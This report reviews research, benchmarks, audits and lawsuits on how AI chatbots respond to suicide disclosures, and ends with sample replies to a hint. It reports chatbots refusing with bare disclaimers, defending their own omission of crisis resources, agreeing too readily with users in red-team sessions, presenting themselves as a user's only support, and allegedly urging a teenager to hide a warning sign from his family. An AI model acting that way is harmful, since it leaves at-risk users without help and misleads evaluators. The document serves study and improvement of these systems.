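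The 6.4% may still underestimate the rate across all conversations, because it excludes the roughly one third in which the model failed at least one criterion for recognizing the crisis. In some of these, the model probably did detect the danger, since clinicians disagreed about whether a reply has to name it. But a model that misses a crisis is probably less likely to mention a crisis line. Models also differed widely. Among the conversations in which each model recognized the crisis, the strongest missed a resource action in 15.9% and the weakest in 69.6%.

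It is unclear why models leave these steps out, but they can usually identify a missing step. Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models pairs of replies, one of the model's own that had failed a criterion and one that met it. When given the criterion, a model could nearly always pick the reply that met it. It usually chose its own reply when asked only which message was better to send. In 39.4% of the explanations about missing resources, the model defended leaving them out.

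Such a defense could sometimes be right. Some people take a referral as a dismissal, and the clinicians' criteria for good support are expert opinion rather than findings from trials.

### Labels, protocols and refusals

A chatbot can also refuse to engage. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models responded to about 3,250 real social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It counted replies that gave only a referral or a disclaimer as refusals. Without further instructions, three models refused at rates that varied with the collection of posts: Phi-4-mini 21% to 28% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 9.5% to 19%, and GPT-4o-mini 3% to 7%. The other five hardly ever refused.

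The researchers then gave the model a label describing the post, a protocol for responding to it, both, or neither. The labels marked a post as concerning self-harm, or listed themes such as loneliness and feeling like a burden. Under the protocol, which the team wrote with its clinicians, the model had to acknowledge the disclosure, check on the person's immediate safety and help them reach support, with more urgent steps at higher levels of concern.

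Another language model checked every reply for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the disclosure or giving false information. Goel and colleagues called a reply risky if it had at least one:

| What the model got with the post | Risky replies |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.8% to 63.9% for Reddit posts, depending on the model |
| Label | For Reddit posts, more in four of the eight models and significantly fewer in none |
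| Protocol | Fewer in 22 of 24 comparisons |
| Label and protocol | Fewer in all 24 comparisons, down to 1.9% to 3.3% for Reddit posts |

The 24 comparisons cover eight models, each tested on three collections of posts. With labels, models refused less often, but their replies didn't improve. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on the Reddit posts fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while its share of risky replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Some models began to recommend irrelevant services or escalate unnecessarily. The protocol reduced risky replies, and it also reduced refusals in the models that refused most. When the researchers suppressed refusal directly in two models, the replies generally became riskier.

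Recognizing that a message is about suicide is therefore not enough for a model to respond well. But the protocol's true effect is probably smaller than the measured one. The same team wrote the protocol and adapted the list of faults, so a model that followed the protocol was likely to do well on the list. Several of the models are also small or old, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about the chatbots most people use now.

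### Do chatbots ask?

Chatbots generally don't assess suicide risk unless someone prompts them to, according to *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 29 papers found in a search up to December 2025. Chatbots were good at empathy and validation, and overtly harmful replies were rare under normal conditions. They did worst when the disclosure was ambiguous or the risk moderate, which is when a direct question would be most informative. Many didn't refer the user to anyone until after several messages.

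VERA-MH is one of the few tests that score whether a chatbot asks about suicide. It was built by Spring Health, a mental health company. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked its scores against ratings by the company's own clinicians. Language models played users with ten profiles in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians rated each conversation on whether the chatbot detected possible risk, confirmed it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and kept to the limits of an AI.

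To get the best rating for confirming risk, a chatbot must ask at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts. In 144 of 270 ratings (53.3%), the clinicians judged that the chatbot had failed to check whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. That share would be higher if it excluded conversations in which the user showed no sign of risk. Only four of the 270 ratings (1.5%) faulted the chatbot for overlooking the risk, so the chatbots usually detected signs of risk but often didn't ask about them.

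Hotline helpers also skipped the question with half of the callers in Mishara's monitoring study, before the national network set standards.

VERA-MH rates a chatbot's failure to ask about suicide as having "high potential for harm". This rating is a clinical judgment, because no trial has shown that asking prevents suicide attempts. But the user's answer can still show whether they need urgent help.

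The clinicians agreed with one another fairly well (0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their most common disagreement was between the two extreme ratings, "best practice" and "high potential for harm". A language model's ratings on the same form agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81. But the models Bentley and colleagues tried as judges flagged only 77% to 85% of what the clinicians considered potentially harmful, so automated scoring will miss some bad replies.

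For a third test, mPACT, 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays for six models. Its maker, Mpathic, is a for-profit company that leading AI developers pay for advice on improving their models, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score on suicide, and GPT-5.2 most consistently avoided harmful replies. Almost all the models had trouble with subtle signs of risk.

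| | DistressBench | VERA-MH | mPACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Scale AI | Spring Health | Mpathic |
| Who plays the user | Nobody; clinicians wrote fixed messages | A language model | Trained psychologists |
| Length | One to five user messages | Up to 20 turns | 10 to 15 turns |
| Main weakness | The user can't react to the reply | Simulated users were only "somewhat realistic" in how they wrote | The maker works for the companies it tests |

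DistressBench has no separate category for asking about suicide, although a clinician could include it among the criteria for a conversation. A model could therefore score well on DistressBench and badly on VERA-MH. Each company behind these tests has a reason to show that chatbots need the kind of expertise it sells, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

### What changes as a conversation goes on

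Someone like Sam may not mention suicide until the tenth message, so it matters whether a chatbot stays engaged. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) asked 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients. Each client revealed seven risk factors, one per message, including hopelessness, a past suicide attempt and a stressful event. The participants rated 829 replies from one open model, OLMo-2-32b.

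The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support. It named a specific service in 41% of replies but invited the client to keep talking about the problem in only 14%. As the conversation went on, the model became more likely to name the risk but less likely to invite the client to keep talking. By the seventh message, an invitation was 16% as likely as at the start.

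Judd and colleagues describe this as withdrawal in response to risk, but the design can't establish that. Every message added a risk factor, so risk and conversation length rose together. The study had no equally long conversations about something harmless for comparison, so the model may stop inviting people to continue in any long chat. The rates also come from one 2025 model, and Judd and colleagues note that other models may differ.

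Other evidence also suggests, but doesn't establish, that chatbots do worse in longer conversations. On DistressBench, models scored 68.5% in conversations with several messages and 74.2% in those with one, though the longer conversations may have been harder. Rein and colleagues tried to have clinicians mark where a conversation went wrong, but the clinicians agreed barely more often than by chance, and the team dropped the analysis. Mpathic's co-founder told Axios that advice tends to get worse in extended conversations.

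Rein and colleagues also published 20 much longer conversations, of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to make one Google model behave badly. The model broke at least one rule in 18 of them, most often by agreeing too readily with the user. Because the testers were trying to cause failures, these sessions don't show how often long conversations go wrong otherwise.

### Older tests and companies' own scores

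Results for chatbots go out of date quickly. In August 2025, a team led by Wojciech Pichowicz published a test of 29 chatbots, 24 designed for mental health. None responded adequately to suicidal messages; 15 gave marginal responses and 14 gave inadequate ones, according to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026). Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave a number for another country. DistressBench can't show whether chatbots now give the right numbers to users outside the United States, because its criteria assume a US user.

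Models already differed widely by then. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested five models on 2,046 messages, most of which showed signs of a mental health crisis. gpt-5-nano and deepseek-v3.2-exp very rarely gave harmful replies, while gpt-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and a version of Grok 4 gave them much more often. An average across chatbots can therefore hide how much a user's risk of getting a harmful reply depends on the model. All five models handled indirect signs of risk poorly.

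Developers also publish their own results in system cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests. OpenAI says its main self-harm score is the share of replies that contain nothing its policies forbid. A reply could pass without asking the user anything or offering much help. The company also says its error rates don't represent average traffic, so a score of 0.93 doesn't mean that 7% of suicidal users get a forbidden reply.

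The scores are hard to compare over time. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an update had raised the score of ChatGPT's default model from 0.874 to 0.933 on conversations about self-harm intent. A month later, in the card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI scored both the old and updated versions at 0.893, probably because the test cases had changed. The Decoder reported that on another OpenAI test that autumn, the share of suicide-related replies that followed the company's rules rose from 77% to 91%.

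OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios, a category broader than self-harm. These included scenarios where the danger comes from the context rather than an explicit request.

Newer models are not always better. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported "some regressions" in how the model responded to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. The company said it had largely dealt with this by updating the standing instructions Claude receives on claude.ai. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that written guidance can change replies a great deal. But the updated instructions do not automatically apply to other companies' apps that run on the same model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews newer versions that Anthropic has since released.

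Anthropic also has a test that is closer to real use. Anthropic says it takes real conversations that users chose to share, in which they discussed suicide, self-harm or other struggles, and has a newer model continue them from the middle. An older Claude had handled some of these conversations badly, so the test measures whether the newer model can correct a conversation that is already going wrong, which is harder than giving a good first reply.

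### An audit of real conversations

The largest study of real use is *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), which audited Ash, a mental health chatbot. Most of the research team works for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash.

They first compared Ash with OpenAI's models on 30 questions about suicide that McBain and colleagues had published in 2025. Clinicians had rated how risky each question would be to answer. Stamatis and colleagues put every question to each model 100 times and counted direct answers:

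| Clinicians' risk rating | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 5% |
| Medium | 66% | 18% |
| High | 56% | 0% |
| Very high | 0.2% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.2 and Ash almost never answered the most dangerous questions directly. GPT-5.2 answered more than half of those in the next-highest risk category, which is worrying. But giving fewer direct answers is not always safer, because some people need one, such as the person in a medium-risk question who discloses suicidal thoughts and asks for advice. Ash seldom answered even the questions with very low risk.

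The team then examined 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot can mention crisis resources itself, and a separate detector shows a banner when it finds signs of suicide risk or self-harm. To find failures, the researchers ran another language model over every conversation four times, and psychologists read the conversations that this model flagged but the detector missed.

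| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the checking model | 576 (in at least one of four runs) | 224 (in at least three of four) |
| Of these, caught by Ash's detector | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Contained real risk | 45 | 35 |
| User got no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

All three failures involved self-injury without suicidal intent. Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 flagged conversations. Psychologists found no risk in 264 of those conversations, and excluding them raises the rate to 0.56%, which is still low.

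The larger uncertainty is about conversations that the checking model did not flag, because nobody read them. If the model missed one in ten conversations with real risk, or about 60, and half of those users got no crisis resources, there would be 33 failures instead of three. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that their rate is a lower bound. Psychologists also had fewer doubtful cases to read in the December batch because its rule was stricter, so the absence of failures that month is weaker evidence than it seems.

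The audit counted only missed risks, so it doesn't show how often the banner appeared for people in no danger, or whether they minded. A mental health app with two safeguards may also perform differently from a general chatbot that someone opens for homework help.

### What happens to the user?

None of these tests measures whether a user felt better, called a crisis line, reached a clinic or attempted suicide. Invented users have no outcomes to measure, and the people who wrote the real posts in *Risk and Refusal* never saw the replies. Even the Ash audit recorded only whether a crisis resource appeared on the screen, and most people given a crisis line's number never use it. Kelly and colleagues call for studies that follow users over the short and long term.

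A high score doesn't show that a response helps people. The standard message in the German trial of automated feedback would meet many of the criteria that clinicians write for chatbots, yet it may have made suicidal thoughts more frequent. That result may be due to chance, but scoring the message against a rubric could not have revealed it.

A low score may be equally misleading. After one of the three conversations that Stamatis and colleagues counted as failures, the user commented that talking with Ash had helped and that the urge to self-harm had gone away. One comment is weak evidence, and a crisis number might have helped too, but the audit has no other evidence of how users felt afterwards.

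## How should an AI system respond to a disclosure?

When a user hints at suicide, a chatbot should probably ask whether they are thinking of killing themselves, keep talking whatever the answer, and help them reach a person. It should almost never alert anyone without the user's consent. But most of the evidence for this comes from studies of human helpers, and nobody has shown that a chatbot that responds this way prevents suicide attempts.

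### What carries over from people to machines

The evidence that asking about suicide is safe applies fairly well to chatbots, because much of it comes from studies that asked in writing. The New York pupils filled in a survey, and participants in the momentary-assessment studies answered automatic prompts on their phones. But the research teams had safeguards. In the study of Chinese outpatients, somebody contacted patients within 15 minutes if they reported strong suicidal thoughts. When someone answers yes to a chatbot in the middle of the night, there is usually no person to follow up.

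Use of crisis lines will probably also be low when an AI system gives the number, since the number is the same and the user still has to dial it.

The benefits of talking are less certain to carry over to chatbots. In the trial of ASIST training, callers improved more with counselors who had learned to explore callers' reasons for living. A chatbot can write the same sentences, but they may help partly because the caller knows a person is giving up time to listen. A chatbot can also talk for six hours and resume the next night, which no hotline counselor does, so studies of hotlines can't show whether that helps or harms.

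### Do people tell a computer more?

People tend to reveal more to a computer than to an interviewer. Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, combined 39 experiments published between 1969 and 1994. Disclosure was 0.62 standard deviations higher on computer forms than in face-to-face interviews. If answers follow a bell curve, the typical person at a computer disclosed more than about 73% of the people interviewed did.

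The difference was only 0.20 compared with paper forms, so most of the effect probably comes from having no interviewer in the room. The effect was larger for sensitive questions and among patients, but it shrank over the years, and the reasons are unclear from the analysis.

The few results on suicide fit this pattern. A scoping review, *Information and communication technology-based interventions for suicide prevention implemented in clinical settings*, describes a 1989 study by Levine and colleagues in which patients seemed willing to tell a computer things they might not tell a clinician. The computer interview also appeared to predict suicidality better than the clinician's. *The prevalence of suicidal ideation identified by the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale* cites evidence that women around the time of childbirth report suicidal thoughts considerably more often on forms they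 complete themselves than to a clinician. Moving a form from paper to a screen does not seem to increase disclosure much. In *A Comparison of Psychometric Properties Between Internet and Paper Versions*, patients rated their suicidality the same online and on paper on one scale, but lower online on another.

A chatbot replies, which a form doesn't, and this may bring back some of the pressure of an interview. But it can't be hurt or worried the way a person can, and that seems to matter to users. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. The most common reason for turning to AI instead of a person, chosen by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry anyone. Only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, which means many had someone but held back.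 About one in five was afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant said that if they went into the hospital, nobody would look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease.

All of these people had already chosen AI, so the survey can't show how many people in general would rather tell a machine. Disclosure also isn't a benefit in itself. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that the link between using chatbots for companionship and lower well-being was stronger among people who disclosed more to the chatbots. Unhappy people may have more to disclose, but the finding doesn't support the idea that confiding in a chatbot is enough.

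### Have any trials followed the users?

No randomized trial appears to have followed users for weeks after a modern general-purpose chatbot asked about suicide or made a referral. The Koko trial described earlier used a simpler bot and followed people for only hours. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review by Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), found 11 studies of chatbots and suicide, only one of which was a completed randomized trial.

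That trial was small and short. Dimeff, Jobes and colleagues (2021), in *Using a Tablet-Based App to Deliver Evidence-Based Practices for Suicidal Patients*, randomized 31 acutely suicidal patients at two US emergency departments. Fourteen got a tablet with an app called Jaspr Health, in which a chatbot guide asked about their suicide risk and helped them write a crisis plan. The other 17 got usual care. Two hours later, the app users were less distressed and agitated than the usual-care group and felt better able to cope with suicidal thoughts.

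The patients had been in the department for an average of 17 hours before they joined the trial, so it partly compared having something useful to do with waiting. The app also taught coping skills and showed videos by people who had been suicidal, and a researcher sat in the room throughout, so the chatbot's questions may have contributed little to the improvement. A later study of ordinary use, *A Suicide Prevention Digital Technology for Individuals Experiencing an Acute Suicide Crisis*, covered 962 patients and also found less distress and agitation afterwards, but it appears to have been a before-and-after comparison.

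The nearest thing to a longer follow-up is a study of Sona, a wellness chatbot, in two groups of adults recruited online (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*). The app first gave everyone the PHQ-9 as a fixed form. Anyone who reported thoughts of death or self-injury saw crisis numbers, and a clinician first tried to phone them about 11 minutes after the alert, on average. In the second group, an AI model also read each conversation after it ended and alerted the clinicians to signs of suicidal thoughts.

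| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the first questionnaire | 624 | 650 |
| Reported thoughts of death or self-injury on it | 81 | 133 |
| Triggered an alert at any time | 81 | 172 |
| Reached by a clinician | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |
| Positive at the start and answered again after 30 days | 47 | 83 |
| Of these, no longer reported such thoughts | 22 (47%) | 45 (54%) |

About half of those who answered the second questionnaire had improved, but regression to the mean would explain some of that. There was no comparison group, and roughly four in ten people didn't answer the second time.

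Although clinicians were ready to phone within minutes, most people did not answer. Yet of the 56 people in the first group whom nobody reached, 48 had at least one more conversation with Sona. A chatbot can evidently stay in touch with people whom clinicians can't reach, though Glasner and colleagues point out that continued use doesn't show that someone is safe.

### Ask directly or wait?

The best argument for asking about suicide is that a hint is ambiguous and only the user can clarify it. A user who writes that everyone would get on fine without him may be lonely, or he may have a suicide plan. A direct question takes a few seconds to answer, and trials suggest that asking is unlikely to do noticeable harm on average.

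The best argument for waiting to ask about suicide is that a sudden question can feel like the start of a procedure. Someone who chose a chatbot because they feared what a professional would do may deny any suicidal thoughts or leave the conversation. People would also learn to ignore the question if a chatbot asked it every time they complained of a bad week.

Some people go further and say a chatbot should not assess suicide risk at all. Elbarbary and colleagues report that chatbots respond appropriately at the extremes of risk but fail to distinguish the levels in between. In one study, they underrated the most acute cases among veterans and overrated the least acute, and GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran. Those models are now old, but the difficulty of predicting suicide has little to do with how capable a model is. Even established clinical scales have pooled positive predictive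 values as low as 5.5%, and most statistical models that predict suicide deaths have values of 1% or less. Saltz and Leibowicz add that clinicians disagree about whether to label people by risk level, since a "low-risk" person may act on thoughts they never mentioned.

The opposing view is that a chatbot should act as a gatekeeper, the usual term for a layperson trained to ask about suicide and connect people to help. One person Saltz and Leibowicz consulted suggested this role. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) judge chatbots partly by the same standard in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*.

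These positions conflict less than they seem to. Ana asked Sam what he was thinking and responded to his answer without grading his risk as low, medium or high. A chatbot can do the same. It needs to find out whether he is thinking of suicide and whether he has already harmed himself today. It doesn't need to predict his risk, and it should never use a "low" score as a reason to offer less help.

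The evidence that asking is safe is fairly good when a person asks and moderate when a machine does. There is almost no evidence that a chatbot's question helps the user, so the case for asking depends on the chatbot doing something useful with the answer. Nepal and colleagues found that current chatbots asked about the user's safety in 72.6% of first replies. However, their simulated users had stated a wish to be dead, suicidal thoughts or an intent to act, which is easier to respond to than a hint like Sam's.

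### A number at once or after listening?

Giving a crisis line number in the first reply means it reaches users who leave after one message and people whose suicide attempt is already under way. It also satisfies the law in New York and California. The argument for listening first is that people can feel dismissed if they are given a number immediately, and may be more willing to accept a suggestion once they feel heard.

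Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible responses to an explicit statement of suicidal thoughts. The favorite was to acknowledge the user and then show standard crisis resources, which participants slightly preferred to showing the resources immediately.

Participants with suicidal thoughts or several signs of risk had a weaker preference for responses that offered resources or a handoff. The researchers took the average rank of the three responses that kept engaging with the user and subtracted the average rank of the three that offered resources or a handoff, so a positive score favors the latter. The score was +1.30 among participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with such thoughts, and +0.07 among those with two or more signs of risk. A chatbot designed around what people without suicidal thoughts consider responsible may therefore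 suit suicidal users badly. But people in a crisis don't always want what would help them, so their preferences are weak evidence of benefit.

No trial has compared giving the crisis line number first with responding first to what the user said. An AI system can usually do both. It can respond to the user in two sentences and give the number in the third, or show the number in a banner while the conversation continues. When a user says that an attempt is under way, the number for emergency services should come first.

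### Continue or stop?

The case for ending the conversation is stronger than its critics usually allow. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can break down in long conversations, so every further exchange with a suicidal user is another chance of a harmful reply. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 54.0% of participants said that an AI had at least once encouraged or normalized something harmful, discouraged them from talking to others, or reinforced an unfounded belief. The share was 66.7% among those with active suicidal thoughts and 90.5% among the 21 who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. Participants with suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits to those without, but more harm.

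But a chatbot that ends the conversation leaves the person alone just after they have disclosed suicidal thoughts, and many have told nobody else. The harm figures also don't show that ending conversations would help. How often people used AI for support was not clearly related to how much harmful chatbot behavior they reported. People in a worse state may have reported more of it because they raised riskier subjects or remembered bad replies better.

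Most chatbots do continue, so how they do it may matter more. Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. All the chatbots recommended help at the start, nearly always in the first reply. After that they diverged:

| | Refusals after which it still recommended help (average, out of 10) |
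|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.01 |

How persistently a chatbot repeats a referral is, on its own, a poor measure of quality. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its referral, but it asked about safety in only 0.7% of replies once the user changed the subject. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support, which is the opposite of what a gatekeeper should do.

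Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was stopping them. Asking matters because a user who fears the police needs a different answer from one who thinks the problem isn't serious enough. But the user's messages were scripted and stayed the same whatever the reply, so the audit doesn't show whether asking about obstacles would have persuaded a real person.

On balance, the case for continuing the conversation is better, but the evidence for it is weak. An AI system can also take extra precautions while it continues. Stamatis and colleagues report that when Ash's detector confirms a risk, the system monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five exchanges.

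### Should it offer to connect the user?

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that people who intend to die need a connection to a trained human, which chatbots don't provide. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. Those patients already had a health professional who could make the introduction, so the result only partly applies to chatbots.

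The main objections are capacity and consent. If 1.5 million ChatGPT users a week disclose suicidal planning or intent and one in ten accepts a live connection, crisis services worldwide would receive about 650,000 extra contacts a month, nearly as many as 988 now receives in total. Users are also divided. In the ranking by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21.8% put an immediate connection to a human first and 24.8% put it last. Offering a connection suits both groups better than transferring users automatically.

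A chatbot can also help people reach out to friends, for instance by helping Sam write a text to Ana. Survey participants who said an AI had more often suggested turning to a friend, relative or peer had higher odds of having contacted someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, 95% interval 1.34 to 3.49). Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting a professional (1.09, 0.66 to 1.86). The first link may not be causal, because people with close friends probably mention them, which prompts the suggestion. But helping with a text takes little effort and doesn't depend on a crisis center having an available counselor.

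A handoff the user agrees to has the best support of anything an AI system could add to a crisis line number, though the evidence is not strong.

### Should it alert someone without consent?

The case for acting without consent is strongest when an attempt is under way, as it is when crisis lines dispatch emergency services, and there may be no one else who knows about the attempt. Clinicians can breach confidentiality when a patient is in imminent danger, and a company with the same information should arguably do as much. But when no attempt is in progress, the system would usually be relying on a detector, and most of its alarms would be false.

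Take a million users, of whom 0.15% are at risk, matching OpenAI's weekly figure for ChatGPT. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%:

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Seven of every eight flagged users are not at risk. With a billion users, there would be about ten million of these false alarms a week.

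A better detector would reduce the problem but not remove it. Glasner and colleagues tested their detector on conversations that experts had labeled. It flagged all 58 that contained active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged 2 of the 309 that showed no sign of a crisis. These figures leave out doubtful conversations, which are the hardest to classify. Even with that accuracy, the detector would flag about 1,500 of the million users correctly and about 6,500 wrongly.

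Such errors are tolerable if the system responds with a gentle question. Most of the 9,985 people wrongly flagged would say no and carry on. At the pessimistic end of the school trial's interval, asking would give suicidal thoughts to 24 more people in every thousand, or about 240 of this group. The true number is probably much lower, possibly zero. Asking also corrects many of the detector's mistakes. If 80% of the users at risk say yes, along with 5% of the others, then 1,140 of the 1,639 people who say yes are at risk, or 70%. The 285 who are at risk and say no still need support, so the system shouldn't treat a no as conclusive.

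A police call can't be taken back in this way. It could also interrupt far fewer than 1,425 attempts. In the US survey, about half as many adults attempt suicide in a year as make a plan, which is equivalent to roughly 1% of those with a plan making an attempt each week. If that rate applies here, about 14 of the 1,425 would make an attempt that week, and police would visit 11,410 homes to reach them, or about 800 homes per attempt. Some of those visits would frighten or injure people, and many users would stop telling the chatbot anything once they heard about them.

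Human review helps a good deal. In Sona's second group, clinicians completed 71 assessments after alerts. Thirty were negative, and only one found current thoughts of suicide. That person described a concrete suicide plan by text message and declined to make a safety plan, and the emergency contact did not respond. The clinician asked the county crisis service for a welfare check, and police visited. The person denied any intent to die and did not go to a hospital. The outcome doesn't show whether the visit prevented an attempt or was unnecessary.

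Surprise is another drawback, even when the caller is a clinician. Several users were glad that Sona's clinicians contacted them but had not expected it, even though some remembered the app's warning. One suggested a clear page about it at sign-up, separate from the terms of service. Getting users' agreement in advance, as OpenAI's Trusted Contact does, avoids much of the conflict over consent. The evidence that alerts without consent save lives is very weak, and the numerical argument against sending them automatically is strong. Alerts without consent are defensible, if at all, only when a user reports an attempt in progress and a trained person has checked the report.

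### Two deaths

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a friend later found months of conversations with a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry. The log is nearly 1,800 pages long. Rottenberg's human therapist did not know she was suicidal.

ChatGPT recommended 988 to Rottenberg, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote in a 2025 essay for the *New York Times* that the chatbot had also urged her daughter to reach out to someone. According to the essay, Rottenberg told her parents in December 2024 that she was suicidal, but she assured them that they needn't worry and didn't tell them how bad it was.

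Her parents chose not to sue. Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. That may be true, but we can't tell from the log whether, without the chatbot, her daughter would have told her therapist or told nobody. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT now recognizes warning signs that emerge over time and encourages people to contact someone they trust. That describes the current system more than the one Reiley's daughter used.

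Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in California in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. Their complaint says that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and that nobody intervened. It alleges that ChatGPT gave him harmful information and offered to help with a suicide note. It also says that when he wrote about leaving a sign for his family to find so that someone would stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it.

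In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. It also said that he had broken the terms of use, and that he had told ChatGPT he had sought help from people around him and been ignored. These are claims by opposing parties in a lawsuit, and they don't all conflict, since a chatbot could repeatedly recommend help and still discourage a boy from telling his family.

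Neither case can show whether a chatbot causes suicides, because nobody can observe what the same person would have done without it. More than 720,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, or about 9 per 100,000. At that rate, about 90,000 of ChatGPT's billion users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

The known cases are also a selected group, because families and courts examine the logs of people who died, while the logs of people who lived mostly stay private. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) counted 11 suicides linked to chatbots since March 2023, stressing that "linked to" doesn't mean "caused by". It also took seriously the stories of people who say ChatGPT helped them through a crisis. More lawsuits have followed, including one described in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, but counting more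 deaths doesn't provide the missing comparison with people who lived.

The logs can still show what a chatbot did. If the Raine complaint quotes that exchange fairly, the chatbot was wrong to urge a suicidal teenager to hide a sign from his family, whether or not doing so changed the outcome. In both cases, the chatbot recommended help and kept the conversation going, and the person died. A safety test that only checked for a crisis number would have passed many of those replies.

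### One message, three replies

Late one night, Sam types to a chatbot: "Can't sleep again. Honestly, everyone would get on fine without me."

An AI system could reply, "I can't help with this. If you are in crisis, call or text 988." This gives Sam a working number at once, which would matter if he were in immediate danger and willing to call. But most people given a number don't use it soon afterwards, and this reply doesn't ask what might keep Sam from calling. It also treats a hint as an emergency without asking what he meant, and he may conclude that he shouldn't have said it. The German trial of automated feedback suggests that an impersonal message might do harm, though that result could be due to chance.

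A warmer reply is: "I'm so sorry you're hurting. You matter so much, and I'm always here for you." Sam may well feel better for a while. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people who reported more warmth from AI also reported better outcomes, though they ranked honesty about limits first and warmth last among seven qualities they wanted. But the reply doesn't establish whether Sam is thinking of suicide, and it doesn't direct him to anyone for help. "Always here" also offers the chatbot as a substitute for other people, and someone who already fears being a burden may gladly accept that offer.

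The chatbot could instead write: "That sounds like a lonely thought to be awake with. Are you having thoughts of killing yourself?" If Sam says he sometimes is, it might reply: "Thank you for telling me. Have you done anything to hurt yourself today?" If he says no, the chatbot asks what has made tonight so bad and responds to what he says. Then it might add: "I'm an AI, so I can't be there with you. Is there someone who could be with you? I can help you write to them. You can also text 988 and keep this chat open while you do. If you don't want to do either, what puts you off?"

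This reply has the most evidence behind it. The first question names suicide and makes it easy to say yes, and the question about today is close to what 988 counselors must ask. The offer to help him write to someone lets him reach Ana without having to find the words alone. Asking what puts him off lets the chatbot correct a mistaken fear, although trials of tailored answers to such fears have had mixed results. Almost all of this evidence is indirect, and nobody has tested the whole sequence on real users.

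The chatbot's response also has to change with Sam's answers. If he says he isn't suicidal, the chatbot should accept his answer for now, mention that 988 also takes calls from people who are just having a bad night, and keep talking with him about why he can't sleep. If he says he has already hurt himself, the chatbot should urge him, before anything else, to call emergency services and get someone to stay with him.
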